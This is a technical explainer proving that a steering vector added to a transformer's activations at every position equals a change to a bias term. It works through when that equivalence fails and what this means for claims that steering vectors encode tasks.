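# Why adding a fixed vector to a transformer's activations is a bias update, and what follows for claims that steering vectors encode tasks

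## Residual streams, bias terms and steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while it runs, to change what it writes. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, do not change. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used such vectors to make models repeat fewer popular misconceptions. They raised the score of Alpaca, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a test that rewards true and informative answers.

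Fine-tuning, the more familiar way to change a model's behaviour, continues training on new examples and so changes some or all of the weights. Steering is applied from outside the model and can be switched off, but it overlaps with fine-tuning because some of a model's weights are bias terms, which only add fixed vectors. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore write a steering vector as an adjustment to a bias term and treat steering as a special case of changing parameters. How exact that match is, and how it affects the common claim that a steering vector "encodes" a task, depends on how a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) carries information from one layer to the next.

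### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width and ranges from several hundred to tens of thousands. The model passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, also called layers, each of which changes them. Any vector computed along the way is an activation. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

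*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each block computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier blocks have added at that position. A vector that a researcher adds at the eighth block is therefore still part of the sum that the twentieth block reads, unless a block in between has cancelled it by adding its negative.

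Write h(l, t) for the residual stream at token position t after block l. Each block consists of two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of them reads the stream and adds its output. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, block l computes

u(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + Attention(h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t))

h(l, t) = u(l, t) + MLP(u(l, t))

where u is the state of the stream halfway through the block. The first line involves every position up to t and the second only position t, because attention is the one part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

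At each position, the attention sublayer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream. It compares the query at position t with the keys at t and all earlier positions, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average the values. An output matrix then maps that average back to d numbers, which are added to the stream. A block runs many such "heads" side by side and adds up their outputs.

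The MLP is simpler. It multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix that makes it wider, typically four times as wide, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to width d. (Many recent models add a third matrix here, whose output gates the entries of the wide vector.)

### Bias terms

All these matrix multiplications are linear layers, functions of the form Wx + b. The product of the matrix W and the input x depends on x, but the vector b, called the bias term, does not. b is fixed after training, so the layer adds the same vector whether x comes from the word "dog" at position 3 or from a semicolon at position 900 of another document.

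A standard block has room for six of them.

| Bias | Linear layer | Where it goes next |
|---|---|---|
| b_Q | query | into the attention scores |
| b_K | key | into the attention scores |
| b_V | value | into the weighted average, then through the output matrix |
| b_O | attention output | to the residual stream |
| b_up | MLP input | through the non-linear function, then through the second MLP matrix |
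| b_down | MLP output | to the residual stream |

The two bias terms that matter most for steering are b_O and b_down, both called output biases. Each belongs to the last linear map of its sublayer, has length d, and is added to the residual stream without passing through another matrix.

Biases make up a tiny part of a model. BERT, a Google model from 2018, has all six kinds, plus further biases in its normalisation steps. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) reports that biases account for 0.09% of the parameters in the smaller version of BERT and 0.08% in the larger.

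Many recent models omit most bias terms. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing biases from the query, key and value projections, the MLP and normalisation as a popular design, names Llama and Google's Gemma as examples, and cites a report that it makes training more stable. Practice varies, even among closely related models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, compared the reference code of several open models with Llama's and found that Alibaba's Qwen2 differs in using query, key and value biases. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) records their removal in the next generation. Raschka, in a survey of open-model architectures updated in April 2026, found attention biases in OpenAI's gpt-oss and in GLM-4.5. An engineer can still add a bias of any value later to a linear layer that lacks one, because a layer without b computes exactly what it would compute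 with b = 0.

### Normalisation

The equations above omit normalisation, which keeps activations at a manageable size. The older form, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Models such as Llama 4 and Qwen3 use a reduced form, RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction, divides by the root mean square of the entries and applies the gain. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) notes that RMSNorm often has no bias either. The position of the normalisation matters for steering because it is the main operation that can alter a vector as it enters or leaves the stream. Below, N is the normalisation and F is a sublayer.

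In a pre-norm model, each sublayer normalises its own input, and the stream becomes x + F(N(x)). The stream itself is not normalised until after the last block, so a sublayer's output bias is added to it unchanged. Most language models since GPT-2 use this layout. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that it trains well without the slow warm-up phase that the earlier layout needs.

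That earlier layout, post-norm, normalises after the addition, so the stream becomes N(x + F(x)). The original 2017 transformer and BERT both use it. Every sublayer rescales the whole sum, including any bias or steering vector added earlier.

A few model families, including OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, normalise the sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, which gives x + N(F(·)). *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1 alongside them. The literature often calls this post-norm too, but "output normalisation" is a less confusing name. As in pre-norm, the running sum itself is not normalised, but an output bias passes through N before being added to it.

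### Steering, fine-tuning and bias-only tuning

Steering at layer l replaces the residual stream by a shifted copy:

h(l, t) becomes h(l, t) + αv

The steering vector v has d entries, and the scalar coefficient α sets its strength. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues found that stronger steering increases the target trait until it plateaus, but makes the text less coherent and less relevant to the prompt. Researchers usually obtain v by averaging the model's activations or by gradient descent.

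They also differ in the positions t at which they add it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) adds the vector only at the final token of the prompt. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, adds the same vector to every token of a block's output, whatever the prompt. Only the second form is a constant offset, meaning a vector that is the same for every input and every position. A bias term acts at every position, so it can reproduce a constant offset but not a shift at one chosen token, even when v is the same.

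Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters but keeps the same operations in the forward pass. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, a linear layer Wx + b becomes (W + ΔW)x + (b + Δb), and gradient descent on some loss finds ΔW and Δb. LoRA, a widely used method, keeps b fixed and restricts ΔW to a product of two thin matrices, whose inner dimension is the rank. Bias-only tuning freezes every weight matrix, so that ΔW = 0, and trains only Δb. In BitFit, the best-known version, Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained all of BERT's biases and a small task-specific classifier on top. It performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets.

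For a linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full fine-tuning trains 16,781,312 parameters, LoRA at rank 4 trains 32,768, and bias-only tuning trains 4,096. The updates also differ in how they depend on the input, which is clearest when LoRA is at rank 1, its smallest setting. A rank-1 update adds one fixed direction to the layer's output but scales it by a number that depends on the input, so its effect can be strong on some tokens and absent on others, whereas a bias change adds its direction with the same strength on every token.

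Researchers already use the terms "steering vector" and "bias" interchangeably. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) placed one trainable vector at the end of every layer, froze everything else and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They call these vectors steering vectors in one sentence and layer-wise biases in the next, and compare their method to BitFit.

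### A vector for Spanish

Suppose a prompt lists ten English words with their Spanish translations, such as dog → perro and cat → gato, and ends with a new English word. A capable model continues with the Spanish for that word, although the prompt never explicitly asks for a translation. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged certain activations over many such prompts and showed that adding the resulting vector to the model's activations on an unrelated text can produce a Spanish translation there. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, repeated this with a Llama model on prompts with scrambled word pairs, such as dog → gato. In the notation above, they used l = 8 and α = 10, with t as the last token of the prompt. The vector pushed the model strongly towards the correct Spanish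 word.

That vector is usually said to represent the task. Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as a compact representation of the demonstrated task, and in an early experiment they took the success of an added activation as a sign that it encodes the task. Such descriptions are not limited to translation. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports as a broad observation that sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and task identity are "encoded" along directions in the residual stream. On this view, the model has a variable somewhere in its middle layers whose value can be "translate to Spanish", later layers use that value, and the researcher has found out how to set it by hand.

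The other answer starts from the fact that adding the vector at every position changes a bias term, which makes it a very small fine-tune. The weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning only have to make the right outputs more likely, and don't have to match a variable the model already uses. The Spanish vector might do the same, shifting the input of every later layer in a way that happens to favour Spanish words, without resembling anything the model computes when a real prompt sets the task.

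The two answers can both be true, since a bias change could in principle write the value that later layers read. But only the first gives us reason to expect that the vector would also work as a detector, where we look for the same direction in the model's activations to tell whether the model is about to translate, refuse or lie.

Even the papers that describe these vectors as representations don't make fully clear which answer they mean. Todd and colleagues add that a function vector only triggers a procedure that the model carries out, and does not perform the task itself. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, overwrite an activation where others add to it. They say that their vector essentially represents the rule in the demonstrations, but they also call it a parameter of the function that the rest of the network computes, and parameters are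 what fine-tuning changes. Shih and colleagues treat it as an experimental question whether an edit changes the state that later layers compute from or biases their computation towards the same output.

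## The proof that a constant offset equals a change of one bias

The case for reading the Spanish vector as a small fine-tune rests on the fact that adding a fixed vector at every token position has exactly the same effect as changing one particular bias term in the network. The proof is very short. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on steering, already described using a steering vector to "bias the forward pass", and the word "bias" is technically accurate when the vector is added at every position.

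### The theorem

Take a pre-norm model and look at the last step of block l. Write z(l, t) for the wide vector inside the MLP at position t, after the non-linear function and any gating. Write W for the matrix that brings z back to width d, and b for the output bias b_down. The block ends with

h(l, t) = u(l, t) + W z(l, t) + b

Model A keeps its original parameters, but a researcher's code adds a fixed vector v, which includes any coefficient α, to h(l, t) at every position of every text. Model B runs without extra code, but its bias in block l is b + v instead of b. The theorem is that, for any input text, each possible next token has the same probability under A as under B.

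For the proof, start with everything that happens before the end of block l. Neither change acts there, so both models compute the same u and the same z at every position. At the end of the block, the two models compute

A: (u(l, t) + W z(l, t) + b) + v

B: u(l, t) + W z(l, t) + (b + v)

Vector addition is associative, meaning that the placing of the brackets makes no difference, so the two results are equal.

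Block l+1 receives the stream vectors at all positions. These are the same in both models, and so are the block's parameters, so its outputs are the same too. The same reasoning covers block l+2 and every later block, then the final normalisation and the output matrix. When the model writes a longer text, the argument applies again after each new token. With the same random draws, A and B write the same reply word for word. (Computers round after each addition, so in practice the last digits can differ.)

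The proof requires adding v at every position. Attention in block l+1 uses earlier positions as well as the current one, so the two models' activations must match at all of these positions.

The proof holds for any fixed vector v, large or small, whether a researcher averaged it from activations, trained it or drew it at random. The identity also works in reverse. If a fine-tuning run changes only b_down in one block, from b to b′, the result is the original model steered by b′ − b.

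Two vectors added at the same place have the same effect as their sum, and if vectors are added at several layers, we can apply the theorem once per layer. The theorem therefore covers the layer-wise vectors of Sinii and colleagues. Their code adds each vector at every token position, so in a pre-norm model, training these vectors is equivalent to training b_down in every block.

### Two tokens in two dimensions

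A small example makes the bookkeeping visible. Let the stream and the MLP's hidden vector both have two entries, and take

W = [[1, 0], [2, 1]], b = (0.5, −1), v = (0.3, −0.2)

where the inner brackets are the rows of W. The changed bias is b + v = (0.8, −1.2).

| Step | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the MLP output, u | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Hidden vector, z | (1, 3) | (0, 1) |
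| W z | (1, 5) | (0, 1) |
| Unsteered result, u + W z + b | (3.5, 4) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Steered: add v to that result | (3.8, 3.8) | (−0.2, 0.8) |
| Changed bias: u + W z + (b + v) | (3.8, 3.8) | (−0.2, 0.8) |

The two tokens have different streams and different hidden vectors, but both move by exactly (0.3, −0.2).

### Which bias matches which site

Researchers add vectors at several points in a block, and each point has its own matching parameter. For a vector added directly to the residual stream, that parameter belongs to the component that last wrote to the stream before that point. The last three rows below are for a vector c added inside a sublayer.

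| Where the vector enters | Matching parameter | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the first block | embedding table | v added to every row |
| Between attention and MLP in block l | b_O of block l | b_O + v |
| End of block l | b_down of block l | b_down + v |
| Output of one attention head | b_O of the same block | b_O + Qc, where Q is the head's part of the output matrix |
| Value vectors of one head | the head's part of b_V | that part + c |
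| Normalised input of a linear layer W′x + b′ | b′ | b′ + W′c |

The edit in the first row adds v to every row of the embedding table. Some models reuse that table as their output matrix, so the edit also changes their next-token scores. But it changes every score by the same amount, and softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives the same probabilities when a constant is added to every score.

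Adding the same vector c to each of a head's value vectors shifts their weighted average by c, whichever tokens the head attends to, because the attention weights sum to one. The output matrix Q then maps c to Qc, so adding Qc to the bias b_O has the same effect.

*Implementing activation steering*, a 2024 tutorial on the forum LessWrong, derives the last row. Adding v to the input of a layer with non-linear function σ gives

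σ(W(x + v) + b) = σ(Wx + (Wv + b))

so a new bias Wv + b does the same job. *implementing activation steering* applies this to the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", by editing a bias in the attention module. The edited model continues "I think dogs are" with "amazing! I love them", and with the sign reversed it continues with "stupid".

The tutorial adds that the method generally doesn't work for the residual stream. That is correct for this method because it moves the vector v forwards into the layer that reads it, while the residual connection carries a second copy of v around that layer. No change to the layer's input bias can supply that second copy. The theorem avoids the problem by moving v backwards.

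### Why the next block's output bias does not match

The end of block l is also the input of block l+1, so it is tempting to put v into an output bias of block l+1. That puts it in too late. Suppose we choose the attention output bias b_O of block l+1. The two versions of the stream after attention are

steering at the end of block l: h + v + Attention(N(h + v))

changed b_O in block l+1: h + v + Attention(N(h))

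Both expressions contain v, but the attention sublayer receives v as input only in the first. They differ by Attention(N(h + v)) − Attention(N(h)), which in general depends on the text, so no other constant in b_O would make them equal. If we change b_down of block l+1 instead, the MLP doesn't receive v either.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the stream be h = 1, the steering value v = 2, and the next sublayer F(x) = max(0, x − 2). Adding v before the sublayer gives x = 3 and F(3) = 1, for a total of 3 + 1 = 4. Adding v to the sublayer's output bias instead leaves its input at 1, so F(1) = 0 and the total is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

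In real models, the choice of bias affects accuracy. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector at the end of the second-to-last block to raise a model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, then moved it to later points in the final block. The vector kept a little over half of its gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 70% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it was added between attention and the MLP, which corresponds to changing the final block's b_O. When it was added at the end of the block, which corresponds to changing b_down, it did only about as well as a vector trained for that position.

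They also trained a new vector directly for the point between attention and MLP. It averaged 38.8% in the Qwen model, which matched the original vector at its original site. So a bias at the "wrong" site can sometimes be trained to an equal score, but that is much weaker than the theorem's conclusion that the two networks agree on every input.

### The identity in published work

Li and colleagues had a form of this result in 2023 and used it to distribute steered models. Their method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), shifts the outputs of selected attention heads before the output matrix:

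x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_h(Att_h(P_h x_l) + α σ_h θ_h)

Here x_l is the stream before attention in block l. P_h maps it down to the size of head h, Att_h mixes in information from other tokens, and Q_h maps the result back to the stream. (Q_h is a slice of the output matrix, not a query matrix.) The vector θ_h is the direction Li and colleagues associate with true answers, σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the strength of the intervention. θ_h is zero for heads they do not intervene on.

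Each Q_h is linear, so we can multiply out the bracket:

x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_h Att_h(P_h x_l) + α Σ_h Q_h(σ_h θ_h)

The last term doesn't contain x_l. It is the same vector for every token and every text, and therefore a bias:

Bias_l = α Σ_h Q_h(σ_h θ_h)

In their preferred setting for LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues intervene on 48 heads with α = 15. Each layer containing any of these heads receives a single vector, no matter how many it contains. Their formula sets the layer's attention output bias equal to this vector, which works because LLaMA has no such bias. In a model that has one, the vector would have to be added to the existing bias.

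They published a LLaMA-2 chat model edited in this way. The model card *honest_llama_7B* describes a later edit of the original LLaMA-7B with the same 48 heads and α = 15. The project's code repository, *honest_llama*, also records the reverse conversion, in which a contributor extracted the bias terms from the published LLaMA-2 model and repackaged them as an ordinary steering intervention in a file of about 0.14 megabytes.

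Justin Ji, who prepared the later models, warns in the repository that the stored version differs slightly from the original procedure in when it edits the activations. For a closer match, Ji suggests switching the biases on only for tokens after the prompt.

Xu and colleagues gave the identity a more general form in 2026. They write steering at the output of any linear layer as

h_{i+1} = W h_i + b + m v

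where m is the strength, and restate it as the update b ← b + mΔb with Δb = v. At this level there is almost nothing to prove, since v and b stand next to each other in the same sum. The residual stream needs the extra observation that, in a pre-norm model, b_O and b_down reach it without passing through another operation.

Their version also includes m explicitly, which is useful in practice because storing the edit in a bias fixes one value of m, while steering code can use a different value for each request.

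### Training the vector and training the bias

The equivalence holds during training as well as for finished models, although a lemma in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) seems to rule this out. The paper compares a steering vector with BitFit restricted to one bias, such as the output bias of attention or the MLP, and concludes that the two receive different gradients.

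The gradient is the vector of slopes that tells the training algorithm how to change each parameter. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at the end of the block, summed over token positions. A steering vector v with coefficient α receives the gradient αg. For the bias, the lemma assumes

y = W h + b, with f(y) then added to the stream

where f is some further function. Changing b changes y one for one, so by the chain rule the bias receives J^T g, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. (The printed formula has an additional factor W^T, which appears to be a slip.) For a bias such as b_up, f contains the non-linear function and the second MLP matrix, and the two gradients do differ.

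For b_down in a pre-norm model, however, there is no f between the bias and the stream, so J is the identity matrix and the bias receives exactly g. With α = 1, the same data and the same optimiser settings, training v from zero and training b_down from its original value produce the same network at every step. With another α, the updates match under plain gradient descent only if the learning rate for the bias is α² times the rate for v.

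Weight decay and architecture can still make the runs differ. Weight decay is a common penalty that pulls trained parameters towards zero. Applied to v, it pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but applied to b_down, it pulls the whole bias towards zero, including the part from pretraining. Architecture matters because the paper's experiments include Gemma 2 models, where f is the output normalisation, so the lemma's conclusion holds even for the output biases.

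### Models without biases

Many current models have no output biases, which might seem to leave the theorem with nothing to change. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". They contrast it with another kind of steering, which removes a direction from the stream. If p is a vector of length one, removing its direction from a layer's output Wz gives

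Wz − p(p^T W z) = (W − p p^T W) z

so a new matrix W − p p^T W has the same effect. The removed part is proportional to what was already there, and a matrix can express that.

A constant offset is different, as the example with two tokens shows. Suppose we may change only W. The matrix

ΔW = [[−0.6, 0.3], [0.4, −0.2]]

turns both hidden vectors, (1, 3) and (0, 1), into v = (0.3, −0.2), so adding it to W reproduces the steering on those two tokens. But for a third token with hidden vector (1, 1), it gives (−0.3, 0.2), which is −v, and steers in the opposite direction. For a hidden vector of zeros, no matrix produces anything except zero.

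Glass and colleagues are therefore right if "weights" means the existing matrices, as it does for the Llama, Qwen3 and SOLAR models in their experiments. Their claim would not hold if the word also covered parameters that could be added to a model, because the edit can add v as the missing bias.

The appendix of *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives a convenient way to picture the missing parameter. A bias is one more column of the weight matrix, multiplied by one more input entry that always equals 1:

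Wz + b = [W b] (z, 1)

A layer without a bias lacks the constant input 1, and none of its other columns can stand in for it on every text.

In models whose layers have no biases, the edit adds a parameter to the architecture, whereas in GPT-2 or BERT it only changes the value of an existing one. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but software written for layers without biases has nowhere to put the new vector, so whoever distributes the edited model has to supply code that handles it.

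### Counting the parameters

A single steering vector has d numbers, so adding one at the end of each of L layers takes L × d numbers in total. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the bias-only study by Sinii and colleagues, has d = 4,096 and L = 32, which gives 131,072.

| What is trained | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One vector at one layer | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| One vector at the end of every layer | 131,072 | 0.0016% |
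| Both output biases in every block | 262,144 | 0.0033% |
| LoRA at rank 4 on every second MLP matrix | 2,359,296 | 0.029% |

Sinii and colleagues ran the comparison in the LoRA row. In this model the second MLP matrix takes 14,336 inputs to 4,096 outputs, so a rank-4 LoRA adds 4 × (14,336 + 4,096) = 73,728 parameters per layer, 18 times as many as a steering vector. At 16 bits per number, all 32 steering vectors together take up about a quarter of a megabyte, while the model takes up about 16 gigabytes.

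## When the equivalence holds and when it fails

The theorem applies when an edit adds the same vector at every position and for every input, at a point that a bias term reaches with no other operation in between. The Spanish vector, as Shih and colleagues used it, is not equivalent to a bias change, because they added it only at the last token of the prompt and a bias acts on every token. Each condition fails for some published steering method. One extra parameter restores the equivalence in some cases, but in others no change to the weights can restore it.

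### Steering only some of the tokens

Let s(t) be a switch that equals 1 at the positions where a researcher adds the vector and 0 everywhere else. The end of block l then reads

h(l, t) = u(l, t) + W z(l, t) + b + s(t) v

If s(t) is 1 at every token, adding v is the same as replacing the bias b with b + v. If s(t) is 1 only at the last prompt token, the edit is a bias applied at that token alone, which a linear layer can't reproduce because it adds the same bias at every token. We can still treat v as an extra column of the weight matrix, but the input to that column is s(t) instead of a constant 1, and code outside the model has to supply s(t).

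In general, fine-tuning can't teach the model to supply s(t) either, because the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Take a translation prompt that ends with a new English word and an arrow, and a longer prompt that starts with the same text but continues with the Spanish word and more pairs. At that arrow, every activation is identical in the two prompts. The researcher steers there in the short prompt and not in the long one, and no setting of the weights can produce both results. (Chat models are a partial exception. A special token marks the point where the reply begins, and the weights can respond to it.)

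The earlier positions matter because later tokens attend to their keys and values. If v is added to every token, each value vector in an attention head of block l+1 moves by W_V v, where W_V is the head's value matrix, and so does their weighted average. If v is added only to the last token, the average at that token moves by αW_V v, where α is the share of attention the token gives to itself. When α is 0.1, the head passes on a tenth of the shift. This calculation ignores normalisation and changes in the attention weights. The weights do change when only the last token is shifted, because its key gains or loses attention relative to the unaltered keys.

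The tokens the model generates are not shifted, but they can attend to the steered token, which affects them like an extra word in the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) makes this comparison exact for a single attention head, with all other activations held fixed. Under a mild condition on the head's matrices, some shift r of the final prompt token gives the head the same output as a prompt one token longer. The shift changes both the key and the value of the steered token, so that it receives the attention two tokens would and contributes the information of both. The required r depends on the text, and the result does not extend to the whole network. Even so, by this result one-token steering is closer to prompting than to changing a bias.

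The two ways of steering also behave differently in practice. Zhu and Zhu tested the same steering directions on the final prompt token alone, on a span of five tokens starting there, and on that token plus everything the model then generated. They used four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families and five tasks, such as refusing harmful requests and formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a given way. Steering throughout sometimes gave the strongest control, but the shorter spans often kept much of that control and reduced accuracy on general tests by less. Success with one-token steering is therefore weak evidence about the effects of the corresponding bias change.

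Raising the coefficient does not remove the difference. For a single head, Zhu and Zhu derive the strength β at which steering one token best imitates steering a whole set of tokens at strength λ:

β = λ × (total attention on the set) / (attention on the one token)

If a head attends equally to 128 steered tokens and λ is 0.1, the formula gives β = 12.8. On OLMo 3 7B, with the same token count and λ, the predicted β had the smallest average error of the strengths tested. But the formula balances only what the tokens contribute through their values, and its attention shares vary across heads and texts, so no single β works for all of them.

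Inference-Time Intervention falls between the two cases. The version that a contributor repackaged in *honest_llama* edits every decoding step but leaves the prompt alone, so s(t) is 0 on the question and 1 on the answer. The models with stored biases have s(t) = 1 on both, so their biases also shift the question's keys and values. This is why Ji warned that the match is inexact and suggested a fix that restores the switch s(t).

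At the end of the last block, adding the vector only at the last prompt token gives the same next-token probabilities as changing the bias. No attention follows, so the scores for the next token depend only on the residual stream at the current position. For a longer reply, the researcher also has to add the vector at each generated token.

The added vector can also vary with something other than position. The image generators in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* run the same network many times per image, and the sampling method combines a pass that uses the prompt with one that does not. The vector depends on the stage of generation and the type of pass, but not on the prompt or the image. The edit is therefore a constant offset within any one pass, while the full method switches between several sets of added biases. A single set could not adjust the two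 types of pass independently.

### Edits that depend on the activation

Many methods change the stream by an amount that depends on its current value, which breaks the equivalence with a bias update. The table shows this for the two tokens from the earlier example, whose unsteered streams were (3.5, 4) and (−0.5, 1). Here v is again (0.3, −0.2) and p is the direction (1, 0).

| Edit | What it adds to h | Token 1 | Token 2 |
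|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | v | (0.3, −0.2) | (0.3, −0.2) |
| Removing direction p | −(p·h) p | (−3.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Removing p only where p·h is positive | −max(0, p·h) p | (−3.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Gated vector: add v only where p·h is positive | v or nothing | (0.3, −0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Overwriting h with (1, 1) | (1, 1) − h | (−2.5, −3) | (1.5, 0) |

Only the first row is a bias edit. Removing a direction even pushes the two tokens in opposite directions. Zhu and Zhu describe this removal as an additive edit whose coefficient can depend on the activation. Glass and colleagues showed that changing weight matrices can reproduce the removal for a layer's output. But the residual stream also contains whatever the embedding and earlier blocks wrote along p, so removing p from the whole stream requires editing every matrix and bias that writes to the stream.

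The one-sided removal in the third row comes from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, where Wu and colleagues use it in training to suppress a concept. Its slope changes abruptly at zero, so neither a bias nor a new matrix in an existing linear layer reproduces it on all inputs. The same is true of the gated vector and of methods that choose the steering strength from the current activation. If a gate were open on every token of every text, the edit would again be a bias change.

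Overwriting an activation belongs in this group, even though the researcher writes in the same vector each time. Replacing the current activation with a fixed vector is the same as adding the difference between them, and that difference varies with the text. Hendel and colleagues use their task vectors this way.

Affine steering mixes the two types. It adds Ah + c, where A is a matrix and c a fixed vector, so c could go into a bias but Ah could not. One such method is LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues compare with steering vectors. LoReFT picks r directions in the stream, collected as the rows of a matrix R, and replaces the activation's coordinates along them with a learned function of the activation:

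h becomes h + Rᵀ(Bh + c − Rh)

In LoReFT's update, the term Rᵀc is constant and the rest depends on h. LoReFT also fails to meet the position condition, since it acts only on prompt tokens. Wu and colleagues applied it to the first five and last five prompt tokens in their experiments.

### Normalisation between the bias and the stream

If a model normalises the sum after adding a sublayer's output bias, a constant vector added after the normalisation may not match any change to that bias. In post-norm BERT, the stream after a sublayer is N(x + F(x)), and the last step of N adds a learned bias, β. Adding a vector v after a block is the same as replacing β with β + v in the block's last normalisation, so the edit is still a bias update, but to β rather than the output bias. BitFit also trains β, so it can learn any constant offset at these points.

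Adding v to the output bias b_down has a different effect from adding it to β, because b_down is part of the input to N. If every entry of v is 1, for example, adding v to b_down changes nothing, because N subtracts the mean. Adding it to β raises every entry of the stream by 1, and the next attention sublayer takes the raised stream directly as input.

Models with output normalisation, such as Gemma 2, instead apply a function N, usually RMSNorm, to the sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. For example, two tokens might have MLP outputs (1, 7) and (1, 1), with the gain set to 1 and (6, 0) added to the output bias.

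| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | (1, 7) | (1, 1) |
| After RMSNorm | (0.2, 1.4) | (1, 1) |
| MLP output with changed bias | (7, 7) | (7, 1) |
| After RMSNorm | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Change that reaches the stream | (0.8, −0.4) | (0.4, −0.8) |

The same bias change adds two different vectors to the stream, and they differ even in direction. To match steering exactly, the model needs a bias after the normalisation, so that the stream becomes x + N(F(·)) + v, and an engineer has to add that bias if the normalisation has none. Training b_down in such a model might well produce behaviour similar to steering, but the network would differ from the steered one.

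### Equivalent parameters, different training runs

Even when two parameters can express the same set of networks, gradient descent may reach a different network depending on which one it trains. The lemma in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* concerns this possibility. Its gradient for a bias, once corrected, is Jᵀg, but Wu and colleagues claim more than that the gradients differ. They write that a steering vector can move in any direction of the residual stream, whereas the BitFit update stays within the column space of one fixed matrix, WᵀJᵀ.

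Neither half of that matrix supports the general claim. The factor Wᵀ, printed in the May 2025 version, should not be there. With a single number in place of each vector, take W = 5 and let f be the identity, so that the layer adds 5h + b to the stream. Raising b by 1 raises the stream by 1, and the gradient for b is g, but the printed formula gives 5g. The lemma uses a square W, so the shapes of the matrices do not reveal the slip. J is also not fixed, because it depends on y and so differs between tokens. Summed over a text, the gradient for the bias is

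J₁ᵀg₁ + J₂ᵀg₂ + J₃ᵀg₃ + …

and this sum need not lie in the column space of any one of the matrices.

The weaker conclusion that the gradients differ still holds for the hidden bias b_up. In an MLP without gating, an entry of b_up receives no gradient at a token where the activation function is flat for that entry, however useful it would be to shift the residual stream.

The same is true of output biases when the output is normalised. RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of its input, so lengthening an MLP output without changing its direction has no effect. In the table above, adding (1, 1) to the second token's output gives (2, 2), which normalises to (1, 1) as before. At that token, the bias therefore receives no gradient along (1, 1), while a steering vector added after the normalisation would receive all of g.

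Even where J is the identity, the coefficient and weight decay can make the runs differ. A one-dimensional example shows how much. Let o be the offset that training adds to the stream, let the loss be ½(o − 1)², and let the pretrained bias be 3. Training should move o from 0 to 1. The middle column below gives o after one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay. The last column gives its final value with a weight decay of 0.1.

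| What is trained | Offset after one step | Final offset with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| The bias, starting from 3 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| v with α = 1, starting from 0 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| v with α = 10, starting from 0 | 1.00 | 0.999 |

The coefficient scales the first step twice, once in the gradient for v and again when it multiplies the change in v. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, rescales gradients to a common size. This removes the factor in the gradient and leaves an offset of about 0.1 after the first step.

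In the last column, weight decay on the bias penalises 3 + o, which keeps o well below its target. Weight decay on v penalises o/α, which is so small at α = 10 that the penalty has almost no effect. To make bias training follow the steering run, an engineer can penalise the bias's distance from its pretrained value instead of the bias itself, and adjust the penalty for α.

Wu and colleagues set weight decay to zero, but they drew the steering strength at random during training, and in half of their objective they replaced the added vector with the one-sided removal from the earlier table. This trains a direction to work at several strengths and to be useful when the model removes it, rather than training a single bias. After training, adding αv at every position with one fixed α is still a constant offset, and in a pre-norm model it is an exact bias edit. So the equivalence can hold for a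 finished steered model even when no bias-only training run resembles the way its vector was found.

### Weight changes that a constant vector only approximates

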